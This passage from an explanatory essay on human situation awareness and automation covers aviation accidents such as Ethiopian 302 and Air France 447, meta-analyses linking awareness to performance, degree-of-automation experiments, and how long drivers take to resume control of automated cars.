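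Investigators also disagree about whether flying more slowly would have freed the hand wheel. FlightGlobal reports that in simulations for the interim report, pilots couldn't move the wheel by hand above 220 knots with the trim as it was, and flight 302 was doing at least 340. According to the final report, the wheel was extremely difficult to turn at both 220 and 340 knots because of the force on the column rather than the speed. The BEA blames the combination of high speed and poor trim.

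The tests described in the final report don't rule out speed as a factor, because the wheel could be "extremely difficult" to turn at both speeds and still be harder to turn at the higher one. The air load on a surface at a fixed angle grows with the square of the speed, so at 340 knots it is about 2.4 times what it is at 220. Slowing down might not have freed the wheel, but it would probably have made it easier to turn.

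Some of the disagreement arises because some people ask whether the aircraft could have been recovered, while others ask whether this crew should have been expected to recover it. The NTSB and the BEA have good evidence that it was recoverable, at least until the crew cut out the trim motor, since another 12 seconds of electric trim would probably have been enough. But the crew had less than two minutes from the first warning to the cut-out, several of their warnings contradicted each other, and the first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience. The BEA thought he was overwhelmed from the start, although he was the one who suggested cutting out the trim. A design that needed pilots to do better than this crew did was a poor one, even if some crews could have managed it.

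### How closely awareness tracks performance

Accidents show that a person can understand a situation and still fail, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to measure awareness and performance in many people and see how closely the two are correlated.

The largest attempt to combine such studies found a weak link between awareness and performance. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) collected 678 correlations between the two from 77 papers, which together used ten ways of measuring awareness. The mean correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

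With a correlation of 0.26, differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. This is because the square of a correlation, here 0.068, gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Skill, luck, measurement error and other factors account for the remaining 93%.

If awareness and performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, then for two operators picked at random, the chance that the one with better awareness also performs better is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

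| Correlation | Share of variation in performance | Chance that the more aware operator performs better |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 2% | 45% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 58% |
| 0.46 | 21% | 65% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 70% |

If the correlation between situation awareness and performance is 0.26, the more aware of two operators will perform better 58% of the time, which is only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

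The correlation also varies widely around the average. Bakdash and his colleagues estimated that individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, and they couldn't explain most of the differences. Awareness may predict performance fairly well in some tasks, while in others people who score higher may do slightly worse, as did Durso's controllers who answered more questions about the present correctly. The researchers concluded that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance, and that the main theories of situation awareness may need revising.

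#### Endsley's more favourable review

Endsley (2021) reached a much more positive conclusion in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. She reviewed 243 studies and found that the two main question-based tests, SAGAT and SPAM, predicted performance equally well.

But her averages, 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, included only statistically significant correlations, the flaw that Bakdash and colleagues pointed out. They were able to use 38 of the 46 papers behind her conclusions about performance. Her method discarded 124 of the 241 correlations in those papers, and the average of those she kept was higher than 92% of the full set.

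A filter like this is bound to raise the average correlation. Half of the studies had 24 participants or fewer. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, or about 0.27 to be "marginally" significant, a level Endsley also accepted. Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, a few studies of that size would reach the lower threshold by chance, and their average correlation would be at least 0.27.

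Endsley also scored how well each measure of awareness predicted performance. A paper received full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, any one correlation has a 41% chance of being significant. With three independent correlations, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 1 − 0.59³, or 79%. Researchers could therefore improve a measure's score just by testing it against more things.

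Endsley's reason for the filter was that not all awareness is relevant to all measures of performance. She is right about this. Nobody would expect a pilot's knowledge of the fuel level to predict how accurately he lands. But to allow for it, she would have had to decide which correlations were relevant before seeing the results, and her method used the results to decide. (She has also replied to critics who call the whole concept circular or impossible to disprove, but that is a separate objection.)

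The average of 0.29 that Bakdash and colleagues got from all 241 correlations may be too high. In fourteen of the papers, researchers had tested another 139 relationships between awareness and performance but didn't give usable figures. Researchers usually leave out the details when a result isn't significant, so including the missing results would probably have lowered the average.

The most recent of these reviews, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, covers studies from 2000 to 2024 and describes the association between awareness and performance as moderate. Only some of its 265 results concern performance, since the review also covers seven factors that may influence awareness. "Moderate" may differ from "weak" mostly in wording, since Bakdash and colleagues themselves call a correlation of 0.29 medium.

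### What a weak correlation can mean

Awareness can be important even when the correlation is only 0.26, because a correlation depends on differences between people. If all the operators in a study understand the situation well enough, what they know will not explain why some do better. Nobody could drive safely without knowing which pedal is the brake, for example, but nearly every driver knows this, so it does almost nothing to predict who will crash.

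#### Noisy measures

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. A test's reliability is how closely its results would agree if researchers could repeat it under the same conditions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Random errors in either measure hide part of the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of awareness measure × reliability of performance measure)

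If the reliabilities were 0.5 for awareness and 0.7 for performance, the square root of their product would be 0.59, and an observed correlation of 0.26 would mean a true one of 0.44. Awareness would then account for 19% of the variation in performance instead of 7%. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for a test that asks someone six questions in half an hour. But the corrected figure depends on the reliabilities assumed, and low enough values can make a weak relationship look strong.

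#### Questions that don't bear on the decision

A reliable test of awareness can still consist mostly of questions that have no bearing on the outcome. Suppose researchers ask drivers ten questions about the traffic, and only knowing the answer to one, about a stationary lorry ahead, affects whether they crash. If the answers are independent and the questions equally difficult, total scores will correlate at 1/√10, or about 0.32, with answers to the lorry question. So even if knowing about the lorry completely determined who crashed, the correlation between total score and crashing would be only about 0.32 in size.

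Researchers can deal with this by stating in advance which questions bear on which decisions and analysing those answers separately. This would address Endsley's point about relevance without researchers choosing the relevant questions after seeing the results.

#### Real independence

Awareness and performance may also really be only loosely connected. People who understand the situation but can't act on it weaken the correlation. So do people with poor awareness who perform well anyway, either because they know their awareness is poor and slow down or because they are lucky, like the driver who never looks left but meets no van.

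The average correlation can also be weak because awareness and performance are strongly related in some people and unrelated in others. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among pilots who can use what they know, and zero among an equal number who can't. If the two groups have the same average scores and the same spread of scores, the correlation for all the pilots together will be 0.25. That is almost the figure Bakdash and his colleagues found, though the match doesn't show that this happened in their 77 papers. Endsley described this pattern in 1990, and it would explain why the results vary so much.

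Researchers can test which of these explanations is right. If the problem is noise, longer and more careful tests should produce stronger correlations. If the problem is irrelevant questions, choosing better ones should have the same effect. If awareness matters only to people who can act on it, the correlation should rise when researchers give everyone the skills and equipment they need.

None of this would show that awareness causes good performance. Poor performance can also reduce awareness, since a pilot struggling with the controls has less attention left for the instruments. The more direct test is to give better information to a randomly chosen group of operators and see whether they perform better as well as know more. Designers of a new display have to run this kind of test anyway, and if they measure only awareness, they may adopt a display that improves pilots' awareness but not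 their flying.

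## How automation changes what its operators know

Designers automate a task to make it faster, more accurate or less tiring, and they usually succeed. But an operator who hands part of a task to a machine also does less of the looking and handling that kept her informed. If she stops following the process closely, she is out of the loop. When the machine then fails, she may take longer to notice the failure and to understand it, and she has to understand it before she can respond.

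### How operators fall out of the loop

#### They check less

People tend to check a machine less often once it has worked well for a while. Suppose an operator looks at a tank's level every 10 seconds when filling it by hand, but only once a minute when an automatic controller fills it. If something goes wrong at a random moment, she will see it after 5 seconds on average when filling by hand and after 30 seconds when using the controller.

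Checking automated equipment less often isn't always a mistake, although researchers call it complacency. An operator who constantly watches a pump that fails once in ten years has less time for everything else. An operator is complacent only if she checks less often than someone who knew the real risk would.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash in Detroit that only one person on board survived. The crew took off without setting the flaps and slats. They were relying on a warning system to alert them, but it had failed.

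#### They watch instead of doing

A person steering a boat by hand knows how she has just turned the wheel, so she notices quickly if the boat doesn't respond as expected. Someone watching an autopilot sees the same compass heading but has to work out what the autopilot was meant to do. Kaber and Endsley cite studies going back to 1969 as evidence that people's speed and reliability in detecting a change depend on whether they are controlling the system or only monitoring it.

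Doing a task also helps people remember it. In memory experiments, people recall words they produced themselves better than words they read. An operator who chose the last three actions probably understands their effects better than one who watched a computer choose them, which helps her diagnose a problem faster.

In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (1997), Endsley and Rodgers had 20 air traffic controllers watch replays of real incidents in which aircraft had come too close together. They stopped each replay twice and asked the controllers about the aircraft. When workload was high, the controllers seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft so they could keep track of more important ones. Endsley and Rodgers suggest that controllers might be in a similar position if computers ever did most of their work. But no comparison group controlled the same traffic,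 so the study can't show how much the controllers missed because they were only watching.

#### The signs of trouble disappear

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust, so the aircraft kept flying normally and the pilot didn't realise how much correction it needed. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered.

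A pilot flying by hand would have felt early on that the aircraft was pulling to one side. With the autopilot engaged, the fault became obvious only once it was severe, so the crew had less time to deal with it and had to diagnose it while the aircraft was falling.

#### They lose track of the mode

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same instruction. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, and Endsley lists a mode error as a possible cause. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

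A pilot who is wrong about which mode the automation is in can read every instrument correctly and still misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. She may look for a fault in the engines or the sensors when nothing has broken. Unlike a missed reading, this error doesn't go away when she looks again, because she interprets each new reading with the same false belief.

### How automation can help people know more

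Automation can also do some of the work of understanding a situation. At the junction, a car with radar could show the driver that the van will arrive in four seconds, which is what she most needs to know and finds hardest to judge. Over the Potomac, an ADS-B display would have alerted the jet's crew to the helicopter 40 seconds before the alert they heard.

Automating routine work can also leave people more attention for the rest of the job. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of automation in rail signalling, from a signaller who set every train's route to a computer that set routes from the timetable. People reported lower workload as the computer did more, even during disruption. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation.

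Lower workload doesn't necessarily improve awareness. A signaller with spare time may think about what the trains will do next, or about something unrelated to the job.

### Degrees of automation

Automation may help or harm awareness, depending on which part of the task it takes over. Researchers often divide a task into four stages. The table shows what a car could do at each stage for a driver waiting at the junction.

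| Stage | What the car could do |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Show her the van on a camera, even if a hedge hides it |
| Analysing information | Estimate when the van will reach her |
| Choosing an action | Advise her to wait |
| Carrying out the action | Hold the brakes on |

A machine can also do more or less within a stage. A car might hold the brakes on only if the driver agrees, or it might do so whether or not she agrees. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more within one. This ranks systems rather than measuring them, and it can't rank every pair. For example, it can't rank a car that analyses the traffic thoroughly but gives no advice against one that analyses little and advises a lot.

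Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off that many researchers expect as the degree of automation rises. People and machines together perform better while the automation works, but performance suffers more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They think people do worse after a failure partly because of lost situation awareness.

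### The early experiments

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends what to do. The help ranged from none to letting the program do everything. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had used it took longer to decide than before. They had also scored lower on awareness, doing worse on questions about what the situation meant but not on questions about basic facts.

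Workload didn't differ reliably between the conditions, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought people had understood less because they took in the program's decisions passively. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the group that lost the most time had used a system that needed their consent before it acted, so asking people to approve each decision evidently didn't keep them actively involved.

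Endsley and David Kaber tested ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students played a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for any that reached the centre. There were always too many to eliminate, so the game required planning which to deal with first. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both drew up the options, chose between them and carried out the choice.

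Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to take over. In the other two, the researchers froze the game and asked SAGAT questions.

In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their plans. They recovered worst from failures at two levels of automation that let them line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were concentrating on what they would do next and missed what was happening. Among Durso's controllers, knowledge of the future was the better sign of efficient work, but here planning ahead seems to have distracted people from a current failure.

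Contrary to the expected trade-off, students understood the situation better when the computer chose the next action or shared the choice, even at full automation, than when they did everything themselves, probably because they were less busy. The level Kaber and Endsley call "automated decision making" was among the best for understanding but among the worst for recovery, so people who understand the game well can still be slow to take it over.

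These comparisons rest on little data. Thirty students completed four trials each, for a total of 120 trials, or about 12 per level, and only half of those measured awareness. Together, the two experiments suggest that automation improves understanding when people would otherwise be overloaded and reduces it when they would have time to think for themselves.

### A fuller test in a simulated space capsule

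Manzey and colleagues used a more demanding task and gave people more training. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system that normally controlled the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically. When a part failed, the student had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand during the repair, which took a minute. Everyone first trained for a day and passed a test.

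The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. A computer gave the second group a diagnosis, the third a diagnosis and a list of actions, and the fourth a diagnosis and a plan that the computer carried out once the student agreed. The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, and nobody had help in the first or the last.

The computer's help improved performance while it was available. Students with help diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while those who worked alone diagnosed 91% correctly. The group with the most automation did best. It kept oxygen within its limits for more of the time and ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two groups with help.

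In the last block, the students who had been getting only a diagnosis or a list of actions controlled the oxygen better than they had in the first block, while those whose computer had carried out the actions did slightly worse. All three groups had become faster at diagnosing faults, so the decline was in skill at controlling the system, not in knowledge of how it worked.

The evidence for this loss of skill is weak, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. They found the loss by combining the two groups that had improved and comparing them with the third. The students had used the automation for only two hours, so the loss might be greater in operators who use it for years.

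#### Looking without seeing

The same experiment shows that people can keep checking a machine without taking in what they see. Before accepting a diagnosis, students looked at about 93% of the readings they needed to confirm it. They gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, a sensible way to save effort. Only the group with the most automation cut back on essential checks, and only for the most complicated faults.

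When the computer then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students accepted it, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the computer was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation just after the computer had given a wrong diagnosis and asked them what the readings had been. Five students had accepted the diagnosis after looking at everything they needed, and four of them couldn't report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low, perhaps because the computer's diagnosis implied a normal flow.

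Eye tracking may not show whether operators are still following what the system is doing, because an operator who looks at every dial may know no more than one who has stopped looking.

Seeing the computer fail made students more thorough. Those who saw it make a mistake early on checked 97% of the essential readings afterwards, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. They kept this up even as their trust in the computer recovered.

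### Combining the experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis tested the lumberjack effect by combining 18 experiments. Three of its four authors also co-wrote the 2020 paper on the effect. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used only rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, then by performance, awareness or workload. They counted two conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly.

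They then calculated Kendall's tau, which shows how well two rankings agree, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. To calculate it, take every pair of conditions. Count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by

√(pairs not tied in the first ranking × pairs not tied in the second)

Among the three groups with automated help in Manzey's first experiment, the group with the most automation controlled the oxygen worst in the last block, and the other two tied. Of the three possible pairs of groups, two therefore have opposite orders for automation and performance, and one is tied on performance. This gives a tau of (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2), or −0.82. That looks like a very strong relationship, although the researchers had called the evidence weak. Tau measures how consistent the order is, not how much worse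 any group performed.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after automation fails | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

Good evidence supports the benefit in normal operation. The other two results support the lumberjack effect much less firmly. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

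The *p*-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction as evidence. Such a test makes sense if the opposite result is impossible or of no interest. Here the opposite result was both possible and of interest, since automation can improve awareness and did so in two of the experiments. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the values, to 0.06 for performance after a failure and 0.10 for awareness, and neither would be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

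The result for awareness also depends heavily on one experiment, which was unpublished at the time and had a tau of −1. Without it, the average is −0.22 and even the one-tailed *p*-value is about 0.10.

The experiments also measured awareness in different ways. Some used SAGAT or self-ratings. In others, researchers used the circular reasoning that Billings warned against by inferring poor awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice.

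#### Where the trade-off gets worse

The meta-analysis also looked for a point at which the harm increases. Six experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out actions. Across these experiments, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that automation does most harm once it starts choosing actions, and recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over.

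There is good reason to expect such a boundary. A person who has to choose an action must understand the situation well enough to choose, even if a computer has done the analysis, while someone who only receives a recommendation can manage with less understanding.

But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, because the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown. In their 2012 experiment, students who received a list of actions did no worse in the last block than those who received only a diagnosis. Performance fell only when the computer also carried out the actions, one stage later than the boundary the meta-analysis proposed. Endsley and Kaber had also found that people recovered worse when they had no part in carrying out the actions. The better-supported advice is therefore to have people carry out at least some of the actions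 themselves if they may need to take over the task.

#### Another test with trained operators

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, found a similar trade-off at Idaho National Laboratory. Sixteen employees ran a simulated chemical plant, heating water and mixing it with a chemical for two customers. Each used four levels of automation over about ten hours. At the highest level, the computer ran everything unless a person overrode it. Some faults were hard to spot, such as a pump that gradually lost flow without any alarm.

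With more automation, the plant stayed within its limits better in normal operation, but operators were less aware of the situation and performed worse when there was a fault. In one intermediate design, the computer suggested actions and the operator approved them. Operators handled faults about as well with this design as with manual control. Another design let operators choose which parts of the plant to automate. It worked better in normal operation, but awareness was no better.

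An earlier version of the experiment, with 101 psychology students who took part for only an hour, found no difference in awareness between the levels of automation. The researchers thought the students might have understood too little at any level for automation to make a difference. People may need some skill at a task before they have much awareness to lose.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

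Most of the people in the 2014 meta-analysis were students. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and one of those three, a study of air traffic controllers, found that the degree of automation had no effect on anything it measured. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would apply to professionals doing complicated work. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies, they had come to prefer testing prototypes to relying on general models "of questionable predictive value".

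Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Crews worked through test procedures for the pressure-relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. At some point a valve failed to close. More automation didn't make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault, and their scores on one measure of awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

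Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test, most importantly because the valve failed but the procedure system didn't. Suppose a driver has come to rely on her car to warn her of approaching vans. To find out whether this has made her less safe when the warnings fail, researchers would have to make the warnings fail, not puncture a tyre. Automation that helps people handle faults could well improve how they handle a stuck valve.

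They also pointed out that the study didn't measure normal performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Its awareness questions were about how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator could answer without knowing the current readings. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference.

The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't changed, but Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more. Self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness, for the reasons that apply to SART, but they should count for something when the objective measure also has problems.

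The reply is right about what the study tested, but Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that designers have little evidence from experts. Their study also matters because it gives some evidence that more automation does no harm when plant equipment fails while the automation is working.

Their other experiments suggest that restoring lost feedback can help, but not always. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson found that transparency, or showing operators what the automation was doing, helped when the automation controlled individual components. They didn't find the same benefits when it carried out whole procedures.

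#### What counts as a failure?

In 2024, the same two researchers argued that experiments had used too narrow an idea of automation failure. In a typical experiment, the automation works perfectly and then stops. In real accidents, it may keep running on false sensor data, as on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, or hide a fault by compensating for it, as on the China Airlines 747. It may also work as its designers intended, but in conditions they didn't foresee.

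Fifteen commentaries responded, and none defended the usual way of simulating failures. Kanaan and Donmez had classified the failures in 164 studies of automated driving and found that 88% of the studies used hidden or unexpected changes in how the automation behaved. Only two studies used failures that arise from how the whole system works, such as automation operating outside the conditions its designers had planned for. The experiments were as limited as Skraaning and Jamieson had suspected, but sudden, unexplained shutdowns were less dominant than they had thought.

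Another commentator noted that experimenters, including himself, usually schedule failures at random. Participants can then learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect a failure. Pilots and military operators learn under which conditions their equipment works poorly, and can watch it more closely then. Experiments may therefore overstate complacency among experienced operators.

Even under a broader definition of failure, the stuck valve isn't a test of the lumberjack effect, because the procedure system was still working. But the broader definition does limit how far designers can apply the 2014 meta-analysis, whose figure for performance after a failure covers only complete breakdowns. In a complete breakdown, people at least know that they have to take over, whereas automation that keeps running on false data may give them no such signal.

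### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

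The BEA reconstructed the flight from its recorders for its final report in 2012.

| Time after autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 46 seconds | Stall warning, which had sounded briefly at the start, begins again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 65 seconds | Aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
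| 97 seconds | Captain returns to the cockpit |
| 100 seconds | Stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Recording ends |

The autopilot's disconnection set off an alarm, and within seconds both co-pilots knew they had lost their speed readings. They needed to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings came back, about a minute later. Instead the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. None of the three pilots said it was stalling, and they never carried out a stall recovery.

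Complacency doesn't explain this well, because the crew noticed promptly that the automation had gone. They failed to understand what happened next, and other effects of automation made it harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but didn't display a clear message about it, so the pilots had to work out the cause from a list of the systems that had stopped working. They also had no training in flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings.

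An A330's computers normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, however hard he pulls back. But when the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers switched to a mode without that protection. The BEA thought the crew might not have understood what the change meant. A pilot who believed the aircraft couldn't stall would have had a reason to disbelieve the stall warning.

The stall warning then became misleading. Its designers had made it ignore the airflow-angle sensors at measured speeds below 60 knots, because those sensors are unreliable when an aircraft is that slow. As a result, the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot judging by the aircraft's response could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

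The pilot flying seems to have believed at one point that the plane was going much too fast. He said he had the impression of "some crazy speed" and extended the airbrakes. Shaking and loud airflow can accompany both a stall and excessive speed, and the BEA considered it possible that he confused the two. If he did, pulling the nose up would have made sense to him.

The crew had less usable time than the four minutes before impact. They had about 45 seconds to lower the nose before the stall, and could still have recovered soon after it began. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The BEA thought that from then on only a very determined crew who understood the situation well might have regained control. The captain had to work out what was happening from instruments that seemed to contradict each other and from two colleagues who could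 tell him only that they had lost control and didn't know why.

Other crews of A330s and similar Airbuses had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, so the sudden return to manual flight didn't make the accident inevitable. Many of those crews had also been slow to recognise the problem or hadn't followed the full procedure, but they had left pitch and thrust more or less alone, which gave them time to work out what was wrong.

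## Taking back control from an automated car

A driver may have five seconds to take back control when an automated car meets a situation it can't handle, and most drivers have never practised doing so. By comparison, two trained pilots on Air France flight 447 had about 45 seconds to prevent a stall after the autopilot disconnected.

Two kinds of automated car rely on a person to take over when needed. With partial automation, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when needed, even if nothing alerts her. At Level 3, she may read or watch a film, and the car issues an alert, called a takeover request, when she has to drive.

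A Level 3 driver who hears the takeover request knows she must act but may know nothing about the traffic around her. A Level 2 driver should already know what the traffic is doing, but she has to realise for herself that the car won't handle what lies ahead.

### Hands first, understanding later

A driver who is reading on a tablet when her Level 3 car sounds a takeover request has to look up, put the tablet down, take the wheel, check her mirrors, decide what to do, and then steer or brake. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers looked up after half a second on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about three.

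To find out how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds. Each showed a three-lane motorway from a car in the middle lane, with four or six other cars around it. After each video, people placed the other cars on a plan of the road and said whether each was going faster or slower than their own car, or at the same speed.

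People's counts of the cars stopped improving noticeably once the videos were longer than 7 seconds. Their judgements of where the cars were stopped improving noticeably after 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20. At first they glanced often between the road and the mirrors, then glanced at the mirrors less, perhaps because they had to find the cars before they could follow them.

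The result for speed is partly due to the videos, in which the other cars' speeds differed from the viewer's by at most 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), and some by only half that. A car gaining at 1.25 m/s is hard to tell from one keeping pace, but a driver would notice a motorcycle closing at 20 m/s much sooner. The viewers also had nothing else to do, while a real driver has to steer as she looks around.

Drivers also need time to anticipate hazards that haven't appeared yet, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a lorry. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator study in which drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds between taking over and reaching a place where such a hazard might appear. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as people who had been driving all along.

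| Time | What the driver has recovered |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Eyes off the other task |
| 1.5 seconds | Hands on the wheel |
| About 3 seconds | First look in the mirrors |
| 7–12 seconds | Number and positions of nearby cars |
| At least 8 seconds | Normal ability to anticipate a hidden pedestrian |
| 20 seconds or more | Small differences in speed between cars |
| Up to 20–40 seconds | Fully steady control of the car |

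These times come from different experiments, so no single driver went through the whole sequence. But the gaps between them are large enough to suggest that a driver can hold the wheel and look at the road for several seconds before she knows what is around her.

### How long takeovers take

Takeover time usually runs from the car's request to take over, or from the first sign of danger if there is no request, until the driver steers or brakes. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers first check their mirrors at about the same time.

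That figure is an average of 520 averages, each from one group of drivers in one set of conditions. The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Individual drivers' times vary more than the group averages do.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
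|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds | More than five |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds | More than five |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 seconds | More than five |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Request given instead of none | −0.58 seconds | More than five |
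| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second | More than five |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |

The first row shows that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. With no need to hurry, they check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they take the wheel. So 2.72 seconds doesn't measure how fast people can take over. Drivers' choice of when to respond may also explain why age had no consistent effect, since an older driver with slower reactions may choose to respond promptly.

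The average takeover time probably underestimates how long a driver would need in a first real emergency. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and people get faster with practice. Researchers also left out drivers who never responded, since they had no takeover time to record. Nearly all the studies used simulators, though, and drivers may have responded more slowly because they knew they couldn't get hurt.

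Takeovers on real roads can be much faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably trained test drivers watching for trouble, not people reading a tablet.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Groups that were slower on average also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds on average, so it may delay the slowest drivers by much more. EE World reports that drivers studied by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent.

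### Why faster is not always better

A driver who takes over quickly may still do it badly. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers given 5 seconds before a collision took over after 2.1 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 2.9 seconds. The faster group also braked and steered more abruptly. A car maker that judged takeover requests only by response time might therefore choose one that startles drivers into braking and steering abruptly.

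Researchers who study takeovers measure the time budget up to the point where the car would reach the obstacle or the automation would stop working, so the budget includes the time the car needs to brake. The driver approaching the lorry at 108 km/h has to start braking when she is two seconds away from it, so a 7-second budget leaves her only five seconds to respond.

Experiments often give drivers seven seconds' warning before they must take back control. Liang and colleagues found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers had tested different drivers in different traffic and disagreed about what counts as a good takeover. One experiment on safety and efficiency found 10 seconds acceptable. In another, older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

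Any fixed time budget will be too short for some drivers, but it can also be too long. If a car asks for help 30 seconds before a problem, the driver may look up, see an empty road and go back to her film. Liang and colleagues propose that results follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly getting worse. They haven't measured this curve, and the decline has more to do with comfort and efficiency than with crashes.

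#### Fitting the time to the driver

Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long this driver will need and add a buffer:

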